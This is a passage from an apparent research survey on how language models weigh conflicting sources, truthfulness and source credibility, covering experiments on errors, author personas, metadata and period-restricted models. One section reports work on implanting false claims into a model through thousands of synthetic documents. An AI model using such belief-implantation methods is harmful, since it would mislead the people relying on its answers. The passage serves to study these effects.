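Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model trained on players up to 1500 failed because its data was less diverse. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but the same may not hold between 1500 and 2000. Moves in common positions did vary less in the corpora that included stronger players. This is suggestive, but it comes from only three corpora, and players can vary their moves without making mistakes, since a position often has several good ones. These 2024 models were small, and chess programs had long been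 far stronger than 1500. The experiment is interesting because it showed a model improving on its sources without any signal about which moves were good.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the same question using a network of facts from Wikidata, a public database, with fictional names for the people, places and other entities. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs about these entities. Each expert knew a fixed share of the facts and had random substitutes for the rest, such as the wrong country for a person's birthplace. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, a model using greedy decoding answered more than 80% of questions correctly. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. Greedy decoding could pick the correct answer despite so little support because the wrong answers were spread over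 many alternatives.

Abreu and colleagues accept that people without expertise often share misconceptions, which voting cannot correct. A model may still learn the right answer if the authors who know it write about the subject more often. Suppose 10 engineers know how a bridge carries its load and 90 other authors share a mistaken idea. If everyone writes about the bridge equally often, the correct account gets 10% of the mentions. If each engineer writes about it 20 times as often as each of the others, the correct account gets 200 mentions for every 90 of the mistaken one, or 69%. It has a majority whenever each engineer writes more than nine times as often as each of the others. In this case, the model's tendency to count mentions instead of authors helps it.

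In their experiment on this mechanism, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and varied how closely experts kept to the areas they knew. With enough experts, models were almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, and accuracy rose as experts kept more closely to their own areas. But in the main text, Abreu and colleagues describe the experts' false beliefs as the same kind of substitutions as before, and don't say that experts shared them. The experiment is therefore more direct evidence that specialization helps than that it can overcome a shared error.

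They also tested questions that no single expert could answer because they required two facts, each known by a different expert. A model with a billion parameters answered 34% of these correctly, compared with 20% for guessing based on which names and relations usually occur together. When the model wrote out the intermediate fact before answering, it got more than 60% right.

### Errors that a model can predict

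In the chess and fact experiments, models could favor the correct answer because many authors addressed the same question. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) studied what happens when correct and incorrect answers to every question are equally common. The work is a single-author preprint on synthetic mathematics, so it needs independent replication, but it controls answer frequency more strictly than the earlier experiments.

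The main corpora contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, solved correctly once and wrongly once. In one version of the corpus, the wrong solution contained a random error, such as simplifying 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* to 2*x* + 11 instead of 2*x* + 15. In the other version, the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed the same false rule, such as multiplying only the first term in a bracket, so that 3(2*x* + 5) becomes 6*x* + 5.

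To measure a model's preference, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have produced for a problem, 12 on average in the random version. He then calculated

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong solution)).

A model that only matched frequencies would score 50%, no matter how many wrong solutions were possible. The table compares this share with two measures that use only the one wrong solution in the corpus. "Pair accuracy" is the percentage of problems on which the model assigns a higher probability per token to the correct solution than to the wrong one.

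| Parameters | Random errors: share against all possible errors | Random errors: share against the error in the corpus | Random errors: pair accuracy | One false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the model gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability against random errors and 48.8% against the false rule. The false rule's solutions were slightly shorter on average, and shorter texts tend to receive more probability, so the small shortfall below 50% doesn't indicate a preference for the false rule. When the two solutions had equal length, the correct one received 49.3%.

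A plausible explanation is that a model can work out a correct solution using rules that also apply to thousands of other problems, but has to memorize each random error separately. A consistent false rule is as easy to apply as the true one, so neither has an advantage. Krestnikov began with a stronger form of this idea, that models favor whichever set of answers can be compressed into the shorter description, but he now treats it as motivation, not something the experiments established.

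The results for smaller models are hard to interpret because these models gave much of their probability to errors that never occurred in the corpus. This happened even in a separate arithmetic test without any false solutions, where the smallest model gave the correct answer only 64.1% of its probability, compared with 99.7% for the largest. The smaller models may therefore prefer correct solutions despite their low shares. In another corpus, where each problem appeared with either a correct or a wrong solution, the share at 86 million parameters was 59.4%, close to the main result. But all these figures come from problems in the training data. On new problems from a larger corpus, the 86-million-parameter model scored 45.5%, and clear results above 50% appeared only at 418 million parameters and above, where Krestnikov also changed the model's design.

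### Why pairwise scoring exaggerated the effect

Researchers often test a model's preference by comparing a correct answer with one wrong answer. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong, but can't predict which of ten possible errors a wrong solution to a given problem will contain. It may give the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.05. The correct solution then wins every pairwise comparison by ten to one, even though correct and wrong solutions have the same total probability. The same kind of split made "genuine" the most probable word for the painting.

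In the main experiment, the correct solution's share was 9 percentage points above 50% when Krestnikov counted all possible errors, and 27.6 points above when he counted only the error in the corpus. Pair accuracy was 37.4 points above 50%. In another test, he assigned each problem a false rule chosen at random from a set. When the set grew from one rule to two, pair accuracy rose from 47.0% to 79.1%, while the share against all possible errors hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. An earlier version of the paper presented this rise in pair accuracy as its main evidence that models prefer the answers with the simpler description. Krestnikov now uses the test to show how much of a pairwise result can come from dividing the wrong answers among several rules.

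He withdrew three claims in all:

- that models prefer the truth more strongly when the false system takes longer to describe;
- that a consistent false rule does better than the truth, which was an effect of its shorter solutions;
- that models of every size prefer correct answers to random errors.

He had also tested the claim about description length by making a single false rule depend on more and more stored numbers. The correct answer's lead over the error that appeared in the corpus grew, but its share when measured against all possible errors did not.

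The simplest version of that rule is the one exception to the finding that models do not filter out consistent errors. It adds the same number to the result of the first multiplication in every problem and leaves the rest of the working correct. When the correct solution was compared with this error, it received 55.6% of the probability at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Solution length cannot explain this preference, and neither can vote splitting, because there was only one possible error. Krestnikov offers no explanation backed by measurements, so it isn't known which kinds of consistent error a model will filter out.

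Vote splitting distorts the measurement of a preference, but it also affects the answers people see, because the model writes a correct solution even when that solution is only the most probable of many. When the 86-million-parameter models solved test problems with greedy decoding, those trained with random errors were right 52.8% of the time and those trained with the false rules were right 35.5% of the time.

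### False answers that follow a pattern

Errors can look scattered and still follow a pattern. Krestnikov tested this with larger models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, using the same list of possible wrong solutions, about 17.5 per problem, to score all the conditions except the single false rule. What varied was how the corpus chose which wrong solution to include:

- When the choice was random, the correct solution's share was between 54.5% and 56.8%.
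- When the choice depended on the last digit of one number in the problem, which a model could learn, the share was between 43.1% and 44.7%.
- When it depended on the last digits of two or three numbers, which the models learned less well, the share was between 47.6% and 49.2%. He tested this only at 418 and 474 million parameters.
- When it depended on all the numbers in a way that no model learned, the share was between 53.2% and 56.1%.

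A single false rule again gave a share close to 50%. Errors that depended on one digit varied from problem to problem, as random errors do, but the models no longer favored the correct solution over them. This suggests that whether models favor the correct solution depends more on how unpredictable the errors are than on how much they vary.

Even with a share below 50%, the correct solution can be more probable than the wrong solution in the corpus. At 474 million parameters, it had 65.1% of the probability when only those two were compared. Both figures would result if, for example, the correct solution had 43%, the wrong one in the corpus 23% and all other possible errors 34%. The saved results do not show whether the models moved toward the false system or only became less sure of the correct solution. The corpora also contained different problems, so one may have been harder to learn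 from than another.

The more often a consistent error appeared in training, the more strongly models preferred it. The smallest models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Random errors were less damaging. With four random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter models gave the correct solution 36.1% of the time, well above the 20% expected if they had matched its frequency in training.

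Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing names consistently, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mix of true and altered paragraphs preferred the true version in 46 to 49% of pairs, close to chance. The matching test with random substitutions was uninformative because there were too many possible false paragraphs to count.

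Real misconceptions are rarely so complete. Someone who misdates a bridge usually gets the rest of the town's history right, and those facts may conflict with the error. In one variant of the mathematical corpus, the falsely solved problems included checks that linked them to other kinds of problem. Pair accuracy rose from 51.4% to 60.5% at 86 million parameters and from 47.2% to 70.9% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov did not measure the share against all possible errors in this variant, so vote splitting may account for some of the increase.

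## How a model tells one kind of author from another

The bridge example treated every text alike, whoever wrote it. In practice, a local historian and a travel blogger write differently, and a model can learn that they also tend to give different dates. The model's degree of belief in 1910 then depends on whose writing the prompt resembles.

### Beliefs conditional on the author

Suppose several types of author have written about the bridge. For a prompt *x* and an answer *a*, the best prediction is a weighted sum over the types:

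P(*a* | *x*) = P(type 1 | *x*) × P(*a* | type 1, *x*) + P(type 2 | *x*) × P(*a* | type 2, *x*) + …

Each term is the product of two probabilities: the probability, given the prompt, that an author of that type is writing, and the probability that such an author answers *a*.

Suppose historians wrote 30% of the texts about the bridge and give the correct date, 1910, in 90% of them. Bloggers wrote the other 70% and give 1910 in 20% of them. The remaining texts give 1890. Historians open 60% of their texts with an archive reference and 2% with a cheerful greeting, while bloggers open 5% of theirs with an archive reference and 40% with a cheerful greeting. If a text opens with an archive reference, the probability that a historian wrote it is 0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05), or about 0.84.

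| Opening of the prompt | Probability that a historian is writing | Probability of 1910 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that distinguishes the types | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Archive reference | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Cheerful greeting | 0.02 | 0.21 |

The first row shows the pooled belief described in the earlier sections. A model that always picks its most probable answer would output 1890 in that row and 1910 after an archive reference. The archive reference is a source cue, which is a feature of a text that indicates what kind of author wrote it.

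Pre-training rewards a model for using source cues. A model that gave 1910 a probability of 0.41 everywhere would have an average penalty of 0.677, while one that could always identify the type of author would have an average penalty of 0.448. The second model's penalty is lower because it would predict both the bloggers' mistake after a greeting and the historians' date after a reference.

### Truthfulness as something authors share

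A type of author can be recognizable across many subjects. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model can use this to partly separate true statements from false ones, even though nobody has labelled them in its training text. The paper calls a group of authors whose texts share features a persona. Its hypothesis is that the model infers from a prompt whether a truthful or an untruthful group is likely to be writing, then continues the text as that group would.

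They tested the idea on small models trained from scratch on arithmetic. Every operator had a true and a false reading. For example, a symbol's true reading might be addition, so that applying it to 3 and 2 gives 5, and its false reading subtraction, which gives 1. Each equation began with a label for its simulated author. In one corpus, two of the four authors used the true reading at least 80% of the time for every operator, and the other two used it at most 20% of the time. In the other, each author was truthful about a different set of operators, so the true reading of every operator still appeared, but no author was reliable about all of them.

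Joshi and colleagues then trained probes to predict, before the model answered, whether its answer would be true. They trained the probes on half of the operators and tested them on the rest. The probes did better when the corpus contained a group of consistently truthful authors, and this held for corpora with 8, 12, 16 and 20 operators. Without such a group, the probes' accuracy varied more from run to run.

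Another test used seven authors and four operators. The training data showed three of the authors using every operator, but never showed the other four using the fourth. When the corpus had a truthful group, the models predicted that authors who were right about the first three operators would be right about the fourth, and that authors who were wrong about them would be wrong again. Without a truthful group, the models predicted that the most truthful of the four authors would get the fourth operator wrong, because the most similar of the other three had misread it.

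A model learns a general category of truthful authors only if the category helps it predict text. Suppose doctors are right about drugs and wrong about bridges, and the reverse is true of engineers. A model can learn both patterns, but a general category of truthful authors would not improve its predictions. Now suppose that authors who cite their sources are right about both subjects. A citation then makes a correct answer more likely in a text about either subject, so one feature improves the model's predictions on both. The model can also apply that feature to a third subject on which it has read little.

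The shared feature could be something other than truthfulness, such as formal prose or agreement with certain well-known facts, which a liar could imitate. A model could learn to recognize a group of authors who share an ideology and a set of mistakes just as easily. Joshi and colleagues did not identify the features their models used, so they say it is hard to conclude that models have robustly learned what truth is. They also made the true and false readings equally easy to compute, so their result is separate from Krestnikov's finding that models favor correct solutions over unpredictable errors.

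### The TruthfulQA experiments

Joshi and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in Alpaca, an early assistant model from 2023. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about topics where misconceptions are common. A probe used the model's activations after the question, but before any answer, to predict whether the answer would be truthful. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that counts both misses and false alarms, was about 65%. The probe must have relied on something in the question, such as its style or a false assumption.

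They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest. According to an automatic judge, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers instead lowered it to 10%. The training and test questions had no facts in common, so the model could not have learned the test answers from the training answers. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia did not help, and fine-tuning on a quarter of the training questions worked as well as using all of them. These results fit the idea that fine-tuning made the model answer as a truthful author would, using knowledge it already had.

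Some of the gain may have a simpler explanation, which is that the model learned to contradict the question. Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, as Joshi and colleagues note, and "no" is often the correct answer. On a different collection of misconceptions, training on true answers raised truthfulness only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%. The evidence that untruthfulness carried over to the other collection is therefore stronger than the evidence that truthfulness did. The improvement on TruthfulQA was also smaller when the researchers rated the answers themselves, from 32% to 58%.

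### Which style wins when authors conflict

In these experiments, the prompt included information about who was writing. A source cue in the training text might also affect what a model learns, and so change its answer to a plain question that contains no cue. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,000 invented people. Each had two conflicting biographies, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects of study and employers. For example, Olivia Hamilton might be born in Nanjing in 2012 in a newspaper-style text, and in Paris in 1803 in a novel-style one. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA2-7B on five texts of each version, then checked which version of each fact had the higher probability under the model when put in a short, plain statement.

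Both versions appeared equally often, so a model that only matched frequencies would show no preference. But the newspaper version was more probable in 60.7% of comparisons with social-media style and 63.9% of comparisons with novels. Newspapers and scientific reports did equally well against each other. Texts with good spelling beat texts with poor spelling in 59.5% of comparisons.

These percentages count how often the model favored one version, however slightly, so they do not mean that it gave the newspaper version a probability of 0.607. Much of the effect came from birth dates, for which the model favored the newspaper version over the social media version 77.6% of the time. The average for the other four kinds of fact was 56.5%. Good spelling shows the same pattern, with 74.5% for birth dates and an average of 55.7% for the rest.

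When Li and colleagues wrote the test statements in the style of a novel, the model still favored the newspaper version over the novel version 64.8% of the time, so it was not simply recalling whichever version matched the style of the test. Three other models, two of them Chinese models tested in Chinese, also favored newspapers over social media, in 57 to 77% of comparisons. Within a model family, the preference grew with model size.

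### The consistency-driven preference hypothesis

Li and colleagues suggest that the models acquired these preferences because newspapers and scientific reports usually agree with the rest of the corpus. On this hypothesis, a model learns which features accompany agreement with other texts and gives more weight to new claims that have those features.

They tested it with invented newspapers, since the model could have no earlier opinion of them. The names fell into two groups, A and B, and a biography might begin "According to" one of these names. The training data covered two sets of people:

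- For the evidence set, a newspaper from each group gave conflicting facts about a person, and further texts with no named source supported one side or the other.
- For the test set, there were only the two conflicting biographies, with no further texts to support either.

When the extra texts in the evidence set supported both groups equally, the model had almost no preference between them on the test set. When more of the extra texts agreed with group A, the model also favored group A's claims about the people in the test set, even though group A had no numerical advantage on those questions. This happened because group A's claims about other people agreed with most of the corpus. The effect also appeared when the groups differed only in whether a volume number was above or below 1,000.

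The same method changed the preference for newspapers over novels. The preference disappeared when the two styles had equal support, and it reversed when nine texts supported the novel version for every one that supported the newspaper version. Agreement with other texts can therefore create and remove such preferences during fine-tuning. Li and colleagues did not run the corresponding experiment in pre-training, so it is still a hypothesis that the original preferences arose this way.

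Agreement is a good guide to accuracy if most authors are right or their errors are scattered, but it can count against an accurate source if most authors share the same errors. Suppose a town archive publishes one text dating the bridge to 1910, and a popular travel site publishes one dating it to 1890. On a hundred other facts about the town, most texts, including the travel site's, repeat an old guidebook's mistakes, while the archive corrects them. The model will learn the mistakes because they appear in more texts, and it will also learn that the archive usually disagrees with the corpus. It may therefore favor 1890 for the bridge, even though only one text supports each date.

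The effect can also help a minority view. If the guidebook had been accurate about the other facts, the archive would have agreed with most texts on them and gained weight on the bridge. Li and colleagues used biographies of fictional people, so neither version was true, and their experiments could not measure how often the mechanism favors the right source. Each test also had equal numbers of texts for the two versions, so the experiments don't show how many social-media posts it would take to outweigh one newspaper article.

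### Learning which sources to learn from

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, designed an experiment in which a model first learns a source's track record and uses it later. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about famous people, with random aliases in place of the names. Separate texts defined the aliases, for example "xyz" as Cleopatra. Each definition opened with one of two meaningless strings of letters, which served as source tags. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers, and definitions with the unreliable tag never did.

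In a later stage, the model trained only on new definitions, all of them correct, some with the reliable tag and some with the unreliable one. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant. The questions contained no tag, so the tag had affected how much the model learned from each definition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

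The effect first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters, and it was stronger when the tags were more dependable. When the tags were right most of the time but not always, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one, even though the training answers contradicted the false definitions.

The position of the cue matters too. The effect appeared on all the tests only when the definitions ended with the person's name, a limit that resembles the reversal curse. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' experiment with invented newspapers, the model's activations separated the two groups of newspapers when the newspaper's name came at the start of a biography, but not when it came at the end.

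One result doesn't fit the simple account. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this. The model still did better with the reliable tag than with the unreliable one on the same test.

### When credibility made little difference

Slocum and colleagues found that credibility had almost no effect in their experiments on implanting false claims. They rewrote their synthetic documents to feature well-known real people and institutions, believable fictional ones, or none. The 70-billion-parameter model came to believe the claims to the same extent in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests. The cause is unclear, because the rewriting also made many documents more generic and the largest drop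 came on a test that itself used highly technical descriptions.

Model size does not explain the conflict with Li and colleagues, since they found stronger preferences in larger models. The difference between the corpora is more important. Li and colleagues gave two versions of each fact equal numbers of texts, so a slight preference could decide between them. Slocum and colleagues trained on 40,000 documents that all supported the same claim. The claim might contradict what the model had learned in pre-training, but none of the new documents contradicted it. Those documents also gave no record of the institutions that could distinguish reliable ones from unreliable ones.

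Source cues may therefore matter mainly when competing claims have similar support. An experimenter could test this conjecture by attributing a false claim to respected institutions and the true one to anonymous authors, then varying the number of documents supporting each.

### Giving the model the source

In standard pre-training, a model usually has to infer a document's source from its text. Developers can supply the source by putting the document's web address before the text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched a standard model's average performance with 33% less data. Training ended with a period without addresses so that the model would also work without them. Tests with scrambled addresses indicated that the addresses helped mainly by grouping documents from the same source, rather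 than by describing the source.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared web addresses with other labels for training documents. When test prompts included five worked examples, a model trained with addresses performed as well after 60 billion tokens as the standard model did after 100 billion. Neither labels for a document's topic and format nor scores for its educational quality sped up training. The result for quality scores casts some doubt on the idea that developers could simply mark good documents as good, though it may only mean that a web address carries more information than a score.

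Supplying the source during training can make a model worse at inferring it. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages in which the researchers controlled the hidden properties of each document. Models trained with labels for these properties were worse at inferring them from a short passage without labels. A user's question is often such a passage, so a model that had relied on web addresses might be slower to recognize what kind of author the question resembles.

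These experiments measured general performance, and none of the three results shows that source labels make a model better at choosing between conflicting claims. Labels would make it easier for the model to learn each source's record, but it might still judge that record by how well the source agrees with the majority.

### How a model stores conflicting facts

A degree of belief of 0.41 in the answer 1910 could come from a single stored fact held with moderate confidence, or from two stored answers that compete whenever someone asks the question. Joshi and colleagues found signs of competition in their arithmetic models. One probe could read the true result of an equation from the activations just before the answer, and another could read the false result, with accuracies between 79 and 100%. Probes for the result of an unrelated operation reached only 24 to 48%. The models seemed to compute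 both results and then output the one that suited the author.

In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) studied the same problem with biographies. They trained four language models, each with between one and four billion parameters, on biographies of 2,000 invented people. For half of these people, the biographies disagreed on one point, such as which university the person attended. A model processes text through a series of layers, and the researchers estimated what it would answer if it stopped at each one. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, a model trained on conflicting biographies and one trained on only a single version became more certain at the same rate until about layer 40. After that, the model without conflicts continued to become more certain, while the other became less certain as the competing answer gained probability. The conflict also appeared in the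 last layers of the other three models.

Pham and colleagues then tried to change the answers by altering attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions in the text. Amplifying the 30 heads that most supported the competing answer made the model switch to it in 84 to 99% of the invented cases, depending on the model. The same method worked in 48 to 78% of conflicts made from real facts. Heads that supported only one of the two answers were rarer for real facts, which may be why those conflicts were harder to control.

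The researchers looked for a common set of attention heads that resolves every kind of conflict and didn't find one. They suggest that separate parts of the model retrieve each fact, and that the prompt determines which signal is stronger. This fits the weighted sum over author types, since a cue could change the answer by strengthening one signal without changing what the model has stored. The evidence is tentative because they mostly examined these heads and left out other components that earlier work has linked to factual recall. A finer search might still find a common mechanism. They also created the conflicts by further training, and conflicts that arise in pre-training may have a different structure.

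### Choosing between sources in a prompt

A model's prompt often contains conflicting sources, for example when an assistant reads several web pages before it answers. This differs from a conflict in training because the model can compare the sources side by side and see their names, and its parameters do not change. A preference for one kind of source in one setting is therefore only indirect evidence about the other.

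*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 models pairs of tables that disagreed about a fictional person, building or event. It attributed each table to an invented source and measured how far the attribution shifted the model's answer. Overall, the models favored government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social-media users. Because the source names were invented, the models could not have learned any particular source's record and must have responded to the type of source.

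The order resembles Li and colleagues' result for newspapers and social media. Schuster and colleagues assume that models pick up human views of credibility from training text, but this link is hard to trace. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) compared models' rankings of news outlets with how often each outlet's name appeared in the same document as the phrase "journalistic standards" in several public corpora. The counts did not match the rankings. This mismatch rules out only one simple explanation, and the models' actual training data was not available.

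Repetition could overturn the preference for official sources. Schuster and colleagues gave models one table from a government agency and two identical tables from social media that contradicted it. When the two social media tables came from different users, the models' answers shifted toward them by an average of 33.9 percentage points. When both came from the same user, the shift was 30.0 points. When a single table named both users, the shift was 6.2 points. The models responded mostly to repeated text and very little to the number of people who agreed, much as pre-training rewards a model for counting mentions instead of authors.

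Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. The researchers then fine-tuned a small model to give the same answer with and without the repeated table. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, the fine-tuning reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the model's original preference between sources.

A model can also judge a source correctly but fail to act on that judgment. According to *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), a benchmark called Learn2Discern separates this failure from poor judgment of the source. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) observed the failure in *The SMeL Test*. They gave models a document from an unreliable source, such as fan fiction, along with some irrelevant web pages, and asked a factual question that only the unreliable document answered. They told the models to ignore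 untrustworthy sources and to admit when no reliable answer was available. Every model gave the unreliable answer more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly always, although all of them could correctly state which sources were better. They did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. Models that reasoned at length before answering also did better. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the rates may have changed.

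A model that is told how accurate a source is may not use that figure sensibly. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions with four options and a hint from a predictor of stated accuracy. A hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance, so it should have no effect. A hint that is right 0% of the time should make the suggested answer less likely. But both models moved substantially toward the suggested answer in both cases.

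Models also differ widely in how they respond to a source's stated reliability. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), the hint was always wrong, and only the stated reliability of its source changed. Google's Gemma followed the hint 1.3% of the time when the prompt described the source as 20% reliable and 58.6% of the time at 90%, while the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 hardly changed. Gemma's response may be reasonable, because a model that is unsure of an answer has good reason to follow a source it believes is right nine times out of ten.

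## Corpora whose authors largely agree

Source cues help a model only where different kinds of author give different answers. If nearly every author gives the same answer, the model will learn that answer regardless of the style or name attached to it. A corpus is homogeneous on a question to the extent that its authors agree about it, so the same corpus may be nearly unanimous that the earth orbits the sun but evenly divided about a tax. The simulated societies provide little evidence about homogeneous corpora because their highest reported tau was only 0.22, so most of the evidence comes from real text.

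### Four causes of agreement

Authors may agree because they examined the evidence independently and reached the same conclusion, or because they share the assumptions of their period or culture. They may also have copied one source, or lived under a government that controlled what they published. A single program may even have written all the texts.

Suppose ten texts describe the water of a spring as safe to drink, and no text disagrees. The vote ratio is 1, but the strength of the evidence depends on how the texts came about. Suppose also that safe water passes a simple test 90% of the time and unsafe water passes it 45% of the time. A pass is then twice as likely if the water is safe, so by Bayes' rule each independent pass doubles the odds that it is. For a reader who starts at even odds, *k* independent passes give a probability of

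2ᵏ / (2ᵏ + 1).

| Why the ten texts agree | Independent passes | Vote ratio | Probability that the water is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten authors ran different tests, which err independently | 10 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Ten authors relied on the one sign their period trusted, that the water looked clear | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| One author ran a test and nine copied the result | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| The government made every author call the water safe, whatever the tests showed | 0 | 1 | 50% |
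| One program, trained on a report of a single test, wrote all ten texts | 1 | 1 | 67% |

A model gets the same training score for answering "safe" in all five cases, so frequency matching makes the model certain in each. The other rows are extreme cases of the correlated authors discussed earlier. Real agreement often has several causes. For example, many laboratories have measured the boiling point of water, but most authors who mention the figure looked it up.

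### Models trained on text from one period

Some developers train models only on text from before a cut-off date. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, explains that historians want such models because a model trained on modern text has learned how the past turned out, and no prompt can fully remove that knowledge. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) makes the same point about asking a modern model to play someone from an earlier date.

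Göttlich and his co-authors built a family of such models called Ranke-4B. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a similar project for Polish, reports that the Ranke-4B models have 4 billion parameters, were trained on 80 billion tokens, and have cut-offs between 1913 and 1946. In an example from the Ranke-4B project's description, the 1913 model's output lists tensions in the Balkans and Austro-German ambitions as the gravest dangers to peace.

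*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of mostly English text from before 1931. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's answers express doubt that there will be a second world war and describe 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels. GPT-1905, a smaller model, has information about Max Planck's early work but none about special relativity or the photon.

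These models have no answer about the photon because their training authors wrote nothing about it. They have a different kind of gap on questions that people of the period discussed and mostly got wrong, where they learned a confident answer and saw little text that contradicts it. The first kind is probably easier to repair through the prompt. Levine and colleagues showed their period models example programs in Python, a computer language from decades after the cut-off, and the models then wrote a few correct programs. All of these were single lines or small changes to the examples. In one case, the model produced a program to decode a cipher by changing a plus sign in the encoding program to a minus sign.

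Levine and colleagues also measured how surprising later history was to their model. For each of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events, they divided the negative logarithm of the model's probability for the text by the text's length. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found a similar rise in TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on text from 1700 to 1913. A modern model from Meta showed no such rise.

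Post-training does not explain the rise, because modern post-training would make later events less surprising. It does affect how these models answer questions. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's modern model Claude to grade talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, and they accept that this pulled its behavior toward the present. After this training, an earlier, smaller version wrote in the numbered lists of modern websites. Luo and colleagues avoided the problem by taking the words of their training answers almost entirely from period documents. They also tested how many events from before the cut-off each model could describe and date correctly. The pre-trained talkie scored 2.9% and the post-trained version 34.5%, so a low score may mean only that a model has not learned to answer questions.

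To find out what the corpus contributed, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web text, with the same design and amount of computation. The twin did better on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference. The comparison shows that the corpus caused the models to differ, but it cannot isolate the effect of the date because, according to the talkie-lm software page, the two corpora also cover different subjects. Old books also contain scanning errors that web pages do not.

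A few stray documents can have a large effect on a model trained on an otherwise uniform corpus. TypewriterLM correctly answered questions about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both answers to volumes of long-running series, which the library's records had dated by the year each series began. No other author in the corpus could have disputed these events, so it contained no competing answers to outweigh even rare mentions.

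A shared period does not guarantee agreement either. TypewriterLM's corpus includes debates in the British Parliament, whose members often disagreed, although almost 98% of the text comes from books in Harvard's library. Most of the text dates from 1800 to 1900, so the typical author wrote well before 1913. Luo and colleagues accordingly describe the model as reflecting "one possible 1913 worldview". Göttlich and colleagues cite a warning from a researcher named Ahmad that period models inherit biases from which archives survived and which ones libraries chose to digitize. Some of the agreement in a period model may therefore come from the loss of dissenters' writing.

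### State-coordinated text

Dissent can also be missing from a corpus because living people can be punished for expressing it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filter Russian-language text on some political topics before training. It notes that in 2023 Russia widened its restrictions on "LGBT propaganda" so far that any public disagreement with the state's position was effectively a crime. Russian web pages on the subject are therefore likely to express one view, even if Russians hold several.

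If the dissenters write nothing, a model that matches frequencies becomes certain of the official view. The vote ratio would still reflect some of the missing dissent, but nobody can calculate it for a real corpus without knowing who stayed silent.

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb, a typical public collection of web text for training models, for state media, meaning news outlets that governments own, fund or manage. They found 118 million articles. Some of these outlets, such as the BBC, have editorial independence, while governments control the content of others. In the English text, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. These figures use the 2025 classifications for every year, but the 2022 classifications give a similar rise, from 33% to 82%.

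Much of the recent rise happened because independent publishers blocked web crawlers, while controlled outlets mostly did not. The publishers withdrew for their own separate reasons, but their combined withdrawal left the remaining state media more uniform. The effect on English as a whole is limited, since all state media made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025.

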